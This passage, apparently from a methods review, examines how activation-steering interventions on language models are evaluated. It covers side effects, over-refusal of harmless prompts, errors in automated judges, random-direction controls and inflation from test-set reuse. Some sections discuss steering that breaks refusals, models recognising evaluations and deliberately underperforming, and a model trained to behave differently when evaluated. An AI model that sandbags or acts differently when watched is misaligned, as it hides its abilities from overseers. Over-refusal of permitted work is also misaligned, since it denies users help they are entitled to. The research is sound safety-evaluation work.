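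Reasoning changed least, with entanglement below 2 per cent in every case. The usual capability benchmarks test reasoning, so they are a poor way to detect damage from steering.

The researchers normally discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities on Alpaca prompts by more than a fixed limit. Without this check, entanglement often more than doubled. Testing on benign prompts therefore filters out some damaging vectors, but the side effects above remained despite the check. Applying the vector only to relevant prompts also reduced side effects in most cases, but steering Llama against hallucination in this way still left it partly jailbroken, more biased and worse at moral judgements.

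Siu and colleagues also rank the methods by dividing the intended effect by the entanglement. This ratio can make a weak intervention look good. One method had some of the best ratios for reducing bias, at 7.05 in Gemma and 8.70 in Qwen, even though its effect on bias was small. Reporting the intended effect and the entanglement separately is more informative.

### Damage around a repaired failure

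Broad benchmarks can miss damage to a model's responses to prompts that closely resemble the ones an intervention is supposed to fix. *PatchBench* measures this damage for interventions that make a model refuse more. It ran 15,314 harmful prompts on eight open models and kept, for each model, 50 clear failures in which the model gave usable harmful help. Starting from failures matters because there is nothing to repair when a model already refuses a prompt.

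For each failure, a language model writes 29 similar prompts. Nineteen keep the harmful aim but change the wording, language, spelling or punctuation. Five keep the structure of the request but give it a harmless aim, and five use its alarming words in a harmless question. One score is the share of the 20 harmful prompts, including the original, that the steered model refuses. The other is the share of the ten harmless prompts that it does not refuse. A model that refused everything would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

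The researchers tested four methods. The simplest adds a refusal vector to the model's activations on every prompt, and conditional steering adds the same vector only when a gate detects harm. AdaSteer adjusts the steering strength for each prompt, and AlphaSteer computes a change that should be zero on harmless prompts. The table gives results for two of the models, as percentages.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful refused | Harmless answered | MMLU | Gemma-3-4B: harmful refused | Harmless answered | MMLU |
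|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 31.2 | 97.1 | 68.3 | 18.2 | 98.8 | 58.4 |
| Vector on every prompt | 88.4 | 47.8 | 62.1 | 87.1 | 28.4 | 41.2 |
| Conditional steering | 81.5 | 70.8 | 68.2 | 58.5 | 76.8 | 57.9 |
| AdaSteer | 88.5 | 65.3 | 62.5 | 87.6 | 86.7 | 54.4 |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7 | 73.8 | 65.8 | 65.8 | 94.8 | 48.2 |

In Llama, the first, third and fourth methods refuse almost the same share of harmful prompts, but the share of harmless neighbours they answer ranges from 47.8 to 73.8 per cent. MMLU and harmless neighbours need to be measured separately, because a method can damage one much more than the other. Conditional steering leaves MMLU almost unchanged in both models, but lowers the share of harmless neighbours answered by 26 points in Llama and 22 in Gemma. Exam questions probably seldom trigger its gate, whereas a harmless question about weapons does. AlphaSteer lowers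 Gemma's MMLU score by ten points, but the share of harmless neighbours it answers by only four.

Comparing the two kinds of harmless prompt helps to locate the fault. AlphaSteer's losses in Llama came mainly from prompts with the same structure as the harmful request, and conditional steering's losses in Gemma came mainly from prompts that shared words with the harmful request. A developer could add harmless examples of the relevant kind to the construction set, but would then need new neighbours for the test.

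The methods ranked differently on Llama-4-Scout, a model with 109 billion parameters. With the vector applied to every prompt, the model kept 94.5 per cent of harmless neighbours and refused 62.5 per cent of harmful prompts. With AlphaSteer, it refused 79.7 per cent of harmful prompts but kept only 74.8 per cent of harmless neighbours. When GPT-4o wrote the neighbours instead of Mistral Large, the harmless score for conditional steering in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 70.8 to 60.6 per cent, but the order of the methods across all models stayed the same.

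### A fixed dose under changed prompts

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, turn the separate measurements into pass marks, which they call gates. They choose a dose on calibration data and then keep it fixed. The first gate requires a strong, stable effect on plain prompts, including an average probability of at least 0.70 for the target answer and a gain of at least 0.15 over the unsteered model. The second allows a loss of at most two points on general ability. The third requires the effect to survive every changed prompt format:

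retention = p(changed prompt) / p(plain prompt)

Here p is the steered model's average probability of the target answer, and the lowest retention must be at least 0.80. All questions are multiple choice. The changes include a role-playing preamble, a rule to always side with humans, answer labels 1 and 2 instead of A and B, and questions encoded in Base64, which writes text as a string of letters and digits.

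The paper reports full gate results for two methods of steering towards refusal, each tested in four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. None of the eight combinations passed the first gate, so none passed on plain prompts but failed under stress. The method of Panickssery and colleagues preserved general ability in all four models, but in three of them its worst retention was too low, at 0.64 to 0.76. The other method, which uses a classifier to find its direction, failed all three gates in every model.

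The only pass on the third gate, by the method of Panickssery and colleagues in Gemma-7B, is less impressive than it looks. The table compares it with the same method's result for hallucination, another target behaviour in the benchmark. All figures except those in the last row are average probabilities of the target answer.

| Gemma-7B | Refusal | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, plain prompts | 0.42 | 0.66 |
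| Steered, plain prompts | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Steered, role-playing preamble | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Steered, rule to side with humans | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Steered, labels 1 and 2 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Steered, Base64 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Lowest retention | 0.83 | 0.61 |

With two possible answers, guessing scores about 0.50. Both vectors fall to that level under Base64, but the refusal vector passes the third gate because its score on plain prompts was lower to begin with. Any method that scores no more than 0.62 on plain prompts can fall to the guessing level and still pass. The hallucination vector misses the first gate by 0.01 and holds up well under the other changes, but it fails the third gate because of Base64.

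The retention formula also leaves out how well the unsteered model performs on the changed prompts. A fall to 0.49 may mean only that Gemma-7B cannot read Base64, which would make it weak evidence about the vector. Comparing steered and unsteered models on the same encoded questions would be fairer. The milder changes provide better evidence, with modest losses and even some gains. Ding and colleagues are right that success on plain prompts does not guarantee a stable effect, but the Base64 results probably overstate how fragile these vectors are.

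### Errors in the judge

A damaged model can score well on both efficacy and safety. One of the five methods tested by Goyal and Daumé optimises the vector directly to make compliant replies more likely. In Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that were answered, by four percentage points, and the share of plain harmful requests that received safe replies, by five. Yet MMLU accuracy fell from 62 to 33 per cent, and the fluency score fell from −3.78 to −15.99. The scoring method probably explains the contradiction. The researchers counted a reply as an answer if it contained no refusal phrase, and as safe if the classifier Llama Guard 2 found nothing harmful in it, so garbled text passes both tests.

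Capability and fluency scores can also miss damage. A short, standard refusal is fluent, so Goyal and Daumé measured fluency only on everyday prompts. Gemma-2-2B scored zero on the maths test before steering because it did not follow the required answer format, so steering could not lower its score. They therefore also graded its answers more leniently, and found little difference between the steered and unsteered models.

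A model that uses tools can score as safe simply because it has stopped acting. The directions of Bonás and colleagues raised this concern. Evaluations should therefore report the share of legitimate tasks the model still completes alongside its rate of unsafe tool calls.

Multiple-choice tests avoid the need to interpret a long reply, but choosing a refusing answer over a compliant one, as in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, is different from refusing a request in free text. The results also depend on the scoring rule. Siu and colleagues first searched the model's output for the letter of an answer. On questions about political views, steered models so often produced neither letter that the researchers switched to comparing the probabilities of the two letters. The first rule measures what a user would see. The second measures which answer the model gives the higher probability, so it can miss the damage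 when a vector leaves that preference intact but breaks the model's ability to answer.

Automated judges also make ordinary mistakes. *PatchBench* uses WildGuard, an open classifier, to detect refusals. Three people labelled 202 of the replies, and WildGuard's labels matched their majority verdict on 92.6 per cent. It missed 11 of 78 refusals and wrongly classified 4 of the other 124 replies as refusals.

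The judge will miss more refusals from a method that causes more of them, although the paper argues that this small bias affects all methods equally. At these error rates, a real difference of 50 percentage points in over-refusal would appear as about 41. The error rates also cannot be the same across methods and types of prompt, because WildGuard reported refusals in 95.6 per cent of one method's replies to harmful prompts, which would be impossible if it missed one refusal in seven there. It must miss a larger share in other groups, so a developer should check the judge separately for each method and type of prompt.

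Some judges return no verdict on some replies, for instance because a safety-trained model declines to assess harmful text. Suppose a judge labels 90 of 100 replies and finds five harmful. Leaving out the other ten gives a rate of 5.6 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 5 to 15 per cent, even if every verdict is correct. If steering makes replies more explicit, the judge may decline more of them, and the steered model will look safer than it is. The number of missing verdicts therefore belongs next to the rate, for both the steered and the unsteered model.

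Using a second judge shows how much a result depends on the first. Bonás and colleagues used three judges for Llama 70B. Steering reduced unsafe calls by all three judges' scores, but the size of the reduction varied widely, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Agreement is weaker evidence when the judges share a weakness. For example, two classifiers trained on similar data may both miss harmful advice in polite language.

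Only people reading a sample of replies can detect such shared errors, and the sample has to include both replies the judge labelled harmful and replies it did not. Korznikov and colleagues read only replies labelled harmful, so their check showed that false alarms were rare but did not show how many harmful replies the judge missed.

Suppose a judge labels 50 of 1,000 replies harmful. Readers confirm 47 of them, then read 50 of the other 950 and find one that is harmful. At that rate, the judge would have missed about 19 harmful replies, which raises the estimated total from 50 to 66. But the sample is so small that the number missed could be anywhere from one to about a hundred. Readers should therefore spend most of their time on the replies the judge called safe, without knowing which came from the steered model.

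## Controls that show the direction matters

A frozen honesty vector might make a model lie less on held-out prompts, with little other damage, for some reason other than that it represents honesty. A push of the same size in another direction might have reduced lying just as much, because a disturbed model may fail to carry out an instruction to deceive.

Random directions can make a model comply with harmful requests, as the tests with 1,000 of them showed. They can also make a model look safer. When Bonás and colleagues added three random directions to Llama-3.1-8B, unsafe tool calls fell by 10 to 15 percentage points.

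A vector that represents honesty has some chance of working on new kinds of prompts. If the vector merely disrupts the model, its effect depends on how easily each behaviour breaks, so the developer has little reason to expect the same effect on those prompts.

| Control | What the researcher does | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Zero dose | Runs the full steering set-up with α = 0 | The software changed the replies, not the vector |
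| Random directions of equal length | Applies them at the same layer and dose | Any push of this size has the same effect |
| Reversed sign | Subtracts the vector instead of adding it | The push has the same effect whichever way it points |
| Wrong layer | Applies the vector where it should not work | The vector works equally well anywhere in the network |
| Shuffled labels | Rebuilds the vector after randomly swapping desired and undesired examples | The effect comes from the examples' topic or format |
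| Equal shift in unrelated outputs | Adjusts the other directions until they change unrelated replies as much as the real one does | The real direction is simply more disruptive than others of its length |

### Zero dose, reversed sign and wrong layer

A zero-dose run, in which the steering strength α is set to 0, takes little compute and matters most when the steered and unsteered replies come from different systems. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses one to check whether its copy of a model still behaves like the version that produced the original replies. The model always picks the most likely next token, so any difference at α = 0 comes from the weights or the software rather than random sampling.

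Reversing a steering vector's sign can reveal that the vector only disrupts the model. Raj had an automated judge rate free-text replies from 0 to 4 for the behaviour each vector was meant to control. Average sycophancy moved in the intended directions, from 2.29 without steering to 2.77 with the vector added and 1.35 with it subtracted. But hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether Raj added or subtracted the vector. The same vectors had moved answers in the intended direction in seven of eight cases on two-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

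The check can fail even when the vector represents the intended concept. If a model never makes unsafe calls, subtracting the vector cannot lower the rate further. The check can also succeed when the vector represents something else. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested vectors meant to reduce sycophancy on 64 facts, each in one version where the user was wrong and another where the user was right. In all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods, steering raised the score for the correct fact when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also lowered that score when the user was right, which suggests that the vector made the model contradict the user. Reversing such a vector would make the model more agreeable, just as reversing a true anti-sycophancy vector would.

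The wrong-layer control also needs random directions, because some layers are more sensitive than others. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a task vector still had an effect after subtraction only in late layers, where other directions of the same length also began to change the answer.

### Ranking the real direction among random ones

To make a random direction, a researcher draws every entry from a normal distribution and scales the result to the length of the real vector. The control needs several random directions, because one doesn't show how much their effects vary. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model towards and away from an outcome labelled "social", and its single random direction lowered that outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two of the doses. The real direction differed from the random one by 18 to 34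 points at those doses, which is large enough for the result to hold. If the real effect had been 8 points, nobody could have told whether it was unusual.

With N random directions, the researcher can rank the real one among them:

p = (1 + number at least as good) / (N + 1)

"At least as good" means an effect of the intended sign that is at least as large. If the real direction were just another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any of the N + 1 ranks, so p is the chance that it would rank at least this high.

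| Random directions at least as good | p with N = 19 | p with N = 59 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 | 1/60 = 0.017 |
| 1 | 2/20 = 0.10 | 2/60 = 0.033 |
| 2 | 3/20 = 0.15 | 3/60 = 0.05 |

With 19 random directions, the real direction must outperform all of them to reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. With 59, it can reach that threshold even if two of them do at least as well.

The 1 in the numerator counts the real direction. Without it, a direction that outperformed every control direction would have a p-value of zero, which no finite number of draws can justify. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2016) warns that many software packages make this mistake, and that zeros cause particular problems when researchers correct for multiple tests. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact for shuffled data under certain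 conditions. With random directions, a low p-value shows only that the real direction is unlike a typical random one, not what it represents.

A researcher who runs several tests needs more draws. The common Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, so with three kinds of control and 59 draws of each, the smallest corrected p-value possible is 3/60 = 0.05. Luo and colleagues first drew 100 directions for each of three controls and found that they could not meet their threshold of 0.01, because 3/101 is about 0.03. They then drew 320 of each.

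### Equal length and equal disturbance

Two directions of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts, because later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. *SteerCheck* therefore matches directions on how far they shift the model's next-token probabilities on neutral prompts. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL = Σ p(t) · log(p(t) / q(t))

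Here p(t) is the unsteered model's probability for the token t, q(t) is the steered model's, and the sum runs over all tokens. KL is zero if steering changes nothing, and for small doses it grows with the square of the dose. If the real vector has a KL of 0.10 and a random direction of the same length has 0.025, the researcher has to double the random direction's length to make the comparison fair.

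Luo and colleagues set all directions to a KL of about 0.10 and applied them at one layer of Qwen3-14B. They measured how far each direction shifted the model's raw scores from the sycophantic answer towards the truthful one, averaged over 128 questions. The real vector shifted them by 4.23.

| Control, 320 directions each | 95 per cent had an effect below | At least as good as the real vector | Corrected p |
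|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0.009 |
| Random, within the eight directions along which activations vary most | 3.84 | 0 | 0.009 |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 | 0.016 |

The vector outperformed both kinds of random direction but missed the 0.01 threshold against shuffled labels. Purely random directions achieved about a quarter of its effect on average, and directions loosely similar to it (cosine similarity of about 0.3) achieved 73 per cent of its effect. Many other vectors would therefore do nearly as well. This detailed comparison covers one behaviour at one layer of one model.

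### Why shuffled labels are hard to beat

Shuffling the labels often leaves much of the direction intact, even though it should remove the labels' meaning. Suppose five pairs of examples each differ by exactly (3, −3). If shuffling reverses two of them, the average difference is (0.6, −0.6), which becomes (3, −3) again when scaled back to the original length. If shuffling reverses three, the rescaled average is (−3, 3), the exact opposite.

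Real pairs are less uniform, so the overlap is only partial. In the Qwen3-14B test, a quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector. All four that matched or beat the real vector had similarities above 0.8. If a vector narrowly fails to beat the shuffled directions, that is therefore weak evidence that it is meaningless, and researchers should report how similar the shuffled directions are to the real one.

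Raj's results follow the same pattern. For each of 109 frozen settings in four models, Raj drew 20 control directions of each of three kinds (random directions of equal length, directions matched on KL, and directions from shuffled labels) and measured the change in the average probability of the intended answer on held-out questions. The real directions raised this probability by 12.4 percentage points on average, while each kind of control raised it by less than half a point. The real direction's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the random directions in 105 settings, of the KL-matched directions in 92, and of the shuffled-label directions in only 79, probably because some of the shuffled-label directions resembled the real one. Raj treats these counts as descriptive because 20 draws are too few to estimate the 97.5th percentile precisely.

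Other meaningful directions can be stricter controls than random ones. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, the vector for the intended task had a normalised effect of 0.54 in Qwen, compared with 0.18 for a random direction of equal length. But three structured comparison directions had effects of 0.61 to 0.67. In Llama, the intended vector had an effect of 0.82, and no comparison direction exceeded 0.09. With only the random direction as a control, the effect would have seemed specific to the intended vector in both models.

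### Sparse features against a fair baseline

Matching also matters when researchers compare two real interventions. Some researchers hope that changing a few relevant features from a sparse autoencoder will control a model more precisely than steering with an ordinary direction. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested this in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* by trying to break refusals in Gemma-2-9B. They compared switching off the features most closely aligned with the refusal direction at layer 20 with steering against the refusal direction at every layer.

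The researchers used six prompt splits. In each, they built the refusal direction from 150 prompts that the model had refused and 108 to 129 harmful prompts that it had answered. They then tested both methods on 160 held-out refused prompts, for a total of 960 tests across the splits. A reply counted as harmful only if it was coherent and Llama Guard judged it unsafe.

When the researchers matched the methods on the total change to the activations, the sparse features still produced 7 to 10 percentage points more harmful replies than the ordinary direction. But the direction spread its change over the whole network, while the features concentrated theirs in one layer. When the researchers applied the direction only at layer 20, it produced more harmful replies than the features. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies.

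| Change relative to activation length | Features switched off | Direction at the same layer | Direction limited to what the features can represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 13.5 | 17.0 | 14.2 |
| 0.20 | 16.3 | 22.1 | 20.0 |
| 0.31 | 20.9 | 49.6 | 41.4 |

A second judge ranked the methods in the same order. The features also had a large advantage in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B. For those two models, however, the researchers compared the features only with a direction applied at every layer, so the same mismatch may explain the advantage.

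Their random control in Gemma-2-27B has a similar weakness. Switching off 1,600 random features produced harmful replies to 2.3 per cent of prompts, compared with 75 per cent for 1,600 selected features. But switching off the random features changed the activations by 2 per cent of their length, while switching off the selected ones changed them by 28 per cent. A random change as large as the selected one might also have stopped the model from refusing.

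The ordinary direction was clearly better than amplifying refusal features for strengthening refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, either method lowered compliance on harmful prompts from 91 to 30 per cent. Using the direction lowered scores on school maths problems by 3 percentage points, compared with 19 for amplifying the features.

### Reading a property without controlling it

A classifier can often detect a property from a model's activations, such as whether a prompt looks like a test. But changing the activations along the classifier's direction may not change what the model does. Suppose test prompts have activations near (3, 3) and ordinary prompts have activations near (1, 1). The direction (2, 2) separates them perfectly. If later layers use only the difference between the two numbers, adding any multiple of (2, 2) has no effect on the output.

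Adding a direction can even have the opposite of the intended effect. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) found cases in 15 combinations of model and concept where a direction detected the concept well, but adding it made the model express the concept less. Testing the direction with its sign reversed would catch this.

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), Agarwal and two colleagues studied the gap using a mistake that is easy to locate, a single wrong plus or minus sign in a long calculation that is otherwise correct. They tested five models of 14 to 72 billion parameters on matrix determinants and integration by parts. They decoded the activations at every layer into scores for plus and minus, and recorded the layer where the written sign's score most exceeded the other sign's. In each model and task, that layer was in the last quarter of the network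 for 70 to 100 per cent of the errors they could locate.

They then replayed each solution and subtracted a direction for "minus" at selected late layers, just before the model wrote the sign. They used 1,000 cases to choose the layers, the direction and the pass criteria, and fixed these before scoring 2,253 new cases. On the new cases, the strongest subtraction flipped 4 to 93 per cent of the wrong minus signs, depending on the model and task. The table gives percentages for determinants, for both sets of cases combined.

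| Model | Errors decided late | Wrong minus flipped | Correct minus flipped | Correct plus flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 97 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Mistral-Small | 95 | 34 | 63 | 79 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94 | 35 | 95 | 0 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80 | 28 | 42 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 72 | 39 | 59 | 10 |

Phi-4's decision was the easiest to locate but the hardest to change. The intervention rarely overturned the written sign because about 15 layers contribute to it and its lead is very large. Agarwal and colleagues predicted this failure before the held-out test, and 23 of their 29 frozen predictions were correct.

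A random direction of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 wrong minus signs, and interventions at control layers had no effect, which shows that both the direction and the layer matter. But in Llama, the intervention also flipped 95 per cent of the correct minus signs, so the direction represents minus signs rather than mistakes. Random directions could not have revealed this, so the researchers had to test the intervention on correct answers too.

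An independent researcher's forum post describes a similar gap for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that notices a test might deliberately underperform, which would hide dangerous abilities. The researcher gave Llama-3.1-8B the same questions framed as a test and as ordinary use, and subtracted the mean activations to get a direction. The direction detected the test on framings not used to build it, with an AUROC of about 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. Controls such as prompt length and format reached about 0.64.

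The researcher then told the model to underperform and steered it along this direction at layer 12. Moving from the most negative dose to the most positive changed accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, short of the 5 points required in advance. Four of 24 random directions did at least as well, giving a p-value of 0.20. At layer 24, steering moved accuracy by 11.3 points, but the wrong way.

The direction also failed to predict which questions the model would deliberately get wrong. Of 153 questions the model could answer when asked to be honest, it got 100 wrong when told to underperform. The AUROC for telling these from the other 53 was 0.54 at layer 24 and between 0.42 and 0.55 across the layers tested, which is no better than guessing. Unreliable labels may partly explain this result. A second way of identifying deliberate errors, which adds noise to the weights and checks whether accuracy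 recovers, agreed with the first on only 54 per cent of the questions.

The steering result is also less conclusive than it looks, because the steering was weak. The KL on harmless prompts was about 0.001, roughly a hundredth of the level in *SteerCheck*, and stronger steering might have had an effect, as it did in a different model. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained that model to add type hints, a kind of annotation, to its Python code mainly when it was being evaluated. Steering made it behave during evaluation as it would in ordinary use, even though the vector came from the model as it was before this training.

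## How repeated tuning inflates results, and how freezing exposes it

When a developer compares many layers and doses and keeps the best, the winning score is usually too high, even if the developer made no mistake. A setting can score well because it works or because the prompts happened to suit it, and picking the highest score selects for both.

### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose that a developer compares 81 settings, the number in Raj's grid of nine layers and nine doses, and that all of them are equally useless. Each would give the desired reply to exactly half of all possible prompts. The developer scores each setting on 100 prompts, so the standard error of a score is

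σ = √(0.5 · 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 percentage points. Any one setting has only a 1 per cent chance of scoring 62 or more. But if the 81 scores are independent, there is a 57 per cent chance that at least one of them reaches 62.

The expected best score is the true rate plus κσ, where κ is the average value of the largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution. For 81 draws, κ is about 2.43, so the best setting is expected to score about 50 + 2.43 × 5 = 62 per cent, 12 points above its true rate. If the developer freezes that setting and tests it on new prompts, its expected score is 50 per cent.

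The table gives this bias, in percentage points, for other searches with the same true rate. The last row uses the 972 settings of the larger search described earlier.

| Settings compared | 100 prompts each | 1,000 prompts each | 10,000 prompts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 81 | 12 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| 972 | 16 | 5.1 | 1.6 |

The bias grows slowly with the number of settings tried, but halving it takes four times as many prompts. Public leaderboards have the same problem on a smaller scale. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that selection inflated one benchmark score by 0.9 points and corrects the score to 78.3 per cent.

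In a real search, some settings are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this case:

overstatement = (1 − h²) · σ · κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences. In the invented search, h² is 0 and the winner's whole lead is luck. If the settings' true rates also varied with a standard deviation of 5 points, σ would be 7.1 and h² would be 0.5. The winner would then score about 17 points above the average setting. It would still be better than average on new prompts, but its lead would shrink by about half.

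Correlation between settings also reduces the bias. Two neighbouring doses tested on the same prompts give many of the same replies, so their scores tend to be too high or too low together. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 would halve it, from 12 points to 6. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) found a similarly strong overlap among 66 image classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85 per cent of images, compared with 62 per cent if their errors had been independent.

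Steering studies differ widely in how noisy their searches for the best setting are. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) first compares two layers and five doses, with five questions for each combination. If the ratings of single replies had a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of five would have a standard error of 9, and the top-scoring of ten equally good settings would look about 14 points better than it is. A separate test set would remove this bias from the reported result, but it would not make the choice of setting more reliable.

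*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) chooses the dose on half of its questions and then freezes it, because choosing on the test data "would inflate the results". However, 12 to 15 per cent of the test questions were also used in tuning. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) instead reduces the number of settings compared. It ranks layers by how clearly the construction examples separate at each one, which requires no validation scores. On multiple-choice questions, steering at the three top-ranked layers achieved a median of 97 per cent of the best possible gain. In the invented search, comparing 3 layers instead of 32 would lower the bias from about 10 points to 4.

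### When one result shapes the next design

The calculation assumes that the developer listed all the settings before scoring any of them. In practice, a developer often sees a score, changes the gate or the construction set in response, and tests again on the same prompts. This adaptive reuse can inflate results far more, because each new design builds on choices that scored well partly by chance.

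Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that reusing a held-out set can inflate results even when the data is pure noise. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin toss, so no method could predict the labels of new examples with more than 50 per cent accuracy. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in both sets, then predicted the label by a vote among the 500 with the strongest training correlations. This classifier scored over 63 per cent on the held-out set.

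With 10,000 examples, picking the best of 81 fixed settings would add only about 1.2 points. The analyst gained 13 points because each attribute had agreed with the held-out labels slightly too often by chance, and the vote combined 500 of these chance agreements. A developer who makes many small changes to an intervention and keeps each one that raises the score accumulates chance gains in a similar way.

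Some of the changes kept this way will be harmful. Suppose a change really lowers the score by 5 points and the measured difference has a standard error of 5 points. The change has a 16 per cent chance of looking like an improvement. When it does, it appears to add 2.6 points on average, so the measurement overstates its effect by an average of 7.6 points.

According to Mania and colleagues, the possible error on n test examples grows with √(log k / n) for k settings fixed in advance, but can grow with √(k / n) if the settings are chosen adaptively, using earlier test results. Going from 81 to 8,100 settings therefore multiplies the possible error by 1.4 if the settings are fixed, and by up to 10 if they are adaptive.

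Machine-learning researchers have reused the same test sets for years, and this has usually inflated results much less than these limits allow. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect by training 36,000 models in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. In each run, they tried 30 random configurations and compared the best one on the test set with the best one on a separate validation set. For eight image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 benchmark, choosing on the test set raised the average test score by 0.08 to 0.18 points. On MRPC, a much smaller language dataset, it added 1.0 to 1.6 points. The ranking of the models hardly changed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) finds no harm from over-tuning in about 60 per cent of the searches it analyses.

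These results are a good reason not to dismiss every study that tuned on its test set. Fregonara and colleagues suggest that researchers simply disclose the tuning. But the conditions that kept the effect small are often missing in safety work. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that test sets in machine learning usually have at least 10,000 examples, whereas JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) suggests that having many possible answers also protects against overfitting, but safety judges usually choose between two labels. Fregonara and colleagues also acknowledge that random search is not adaptive. A stable ranking does little to support a developer's claim that attacks succeed less than 5 per cent of the time, because that claim depends on the rate itself.

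### Limiting what a test set reveals

Two methods from 2015 allow repeated use of a test set by restricting the feedback. Dwork and colleagues call theirs a reusable holdout. The developer can study the development data freely but can query the held-out data only through an algorithm, Thresholdout, which works as follows:

1. It computes the candidate's average score on the development data and on the held-out data.
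2. If the two are close, it returns the development score. The developer learns only that the scores roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The threshold is also slightly random. If it is about 4 points, a candidate that scores 62 per cent in development and 60 per cent on the held-out data gets the answer 62, while one that scores 62 and 50 gets an answer near 50 and reduces the budget. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics that reveal almost nothing about any single record. It keeps the answers from depending much on individual test examples, so the developer cannot fit a design to those examples.

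In the coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout with a 4-point threshold kept the analyst from overfitting to the held-out set. The number of queries Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of that set, as long as few of those queries reveal overfitting.

With 100 prompts in each set, the method hardly works. At a true rate of 50 per cent, the difference between the two sets' scores has a standard error of 7 points. More than half of all candidates would therefore exceed a 4-point threshold by chance, and each of these would use up some of the budget. The theorem's formal guarantee requires about 1.3 million held-out examples for 81 queries, a tolerance of 10 points, 95 per cent confidence and the smallest possible budget. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their own experiment worked with 10,000 examples, still far more than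 100.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a method for competitions in which teams repeatedly submit predictions to a public leaderboard. The method releases a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Suppose the best failure rate so far is 20 per cent and the margin is 5 points. If a new version fails on 17 per cent of the prompts, the team still sees 20 per cent. If it fails on 14 per cent, the team sees 15 per cent, because the method also rounds scores to the nearest multiple of the margin. With this margin, the displayed rate can improve only about 20 times, however many versions the team submits, so the team learns little about individual test examples.

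Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder with an attack that submits many random sets of labels, keeps those that score better than chance and combines them by majority vote. On 4,000 hidden labels, the attack inflated the score greatly on an ordinary leaderboard but only slightly on the Ladder. In a real competition with 1,785 valid submissions, the two leaderboards were nearly identical because the competitors had overfitted very little.

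The Ladder's possible error shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of test examples, so halving the error takes about eight times as many examples. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of examples needed for an error of ε grows with M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts one participant controls. With one account and an error of 5 points (ε = 0.05), M/ε³ is 8,000, before constants and logarithmic factors.

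A small test set also hides real progress. One version of the Ladder automatically sets the margin to one standard error of the difference between the old and new interventions' scores. If the two interventions give different results on 20 of 100 prompts, the margin is about 4.5 points. The Ladder would usually not report a new score for a change that really prevents three more failures per 100 prompts. It also tracks only one number, while a safety test needs to measure at least attack success, over-refusal and capability.

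### A search that ended before the test

With a few hundred prompts, it is simpler to do all the tuning on other data and allow no changes after the test. Raj ran the search this way on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The search covered seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for short-term reward, and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. Raj studied how far a developer can push each behaviour before the model loses too much general ability, and calls this limit the behaviour–capability frontier.

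| Decision | Data |
|---|---|
| Direction | 204 to 900 construction examples per behaviour |
| Layer | 68 to 300 validation examples per behaviour |
| Dose | The same validation examples, plus about 1,500 questions from each of three capability benchmarks |
| Confirmation | 68 to 300 new examples per behaviour, plus 1,172 to 1,500 new questions from each benchmark |

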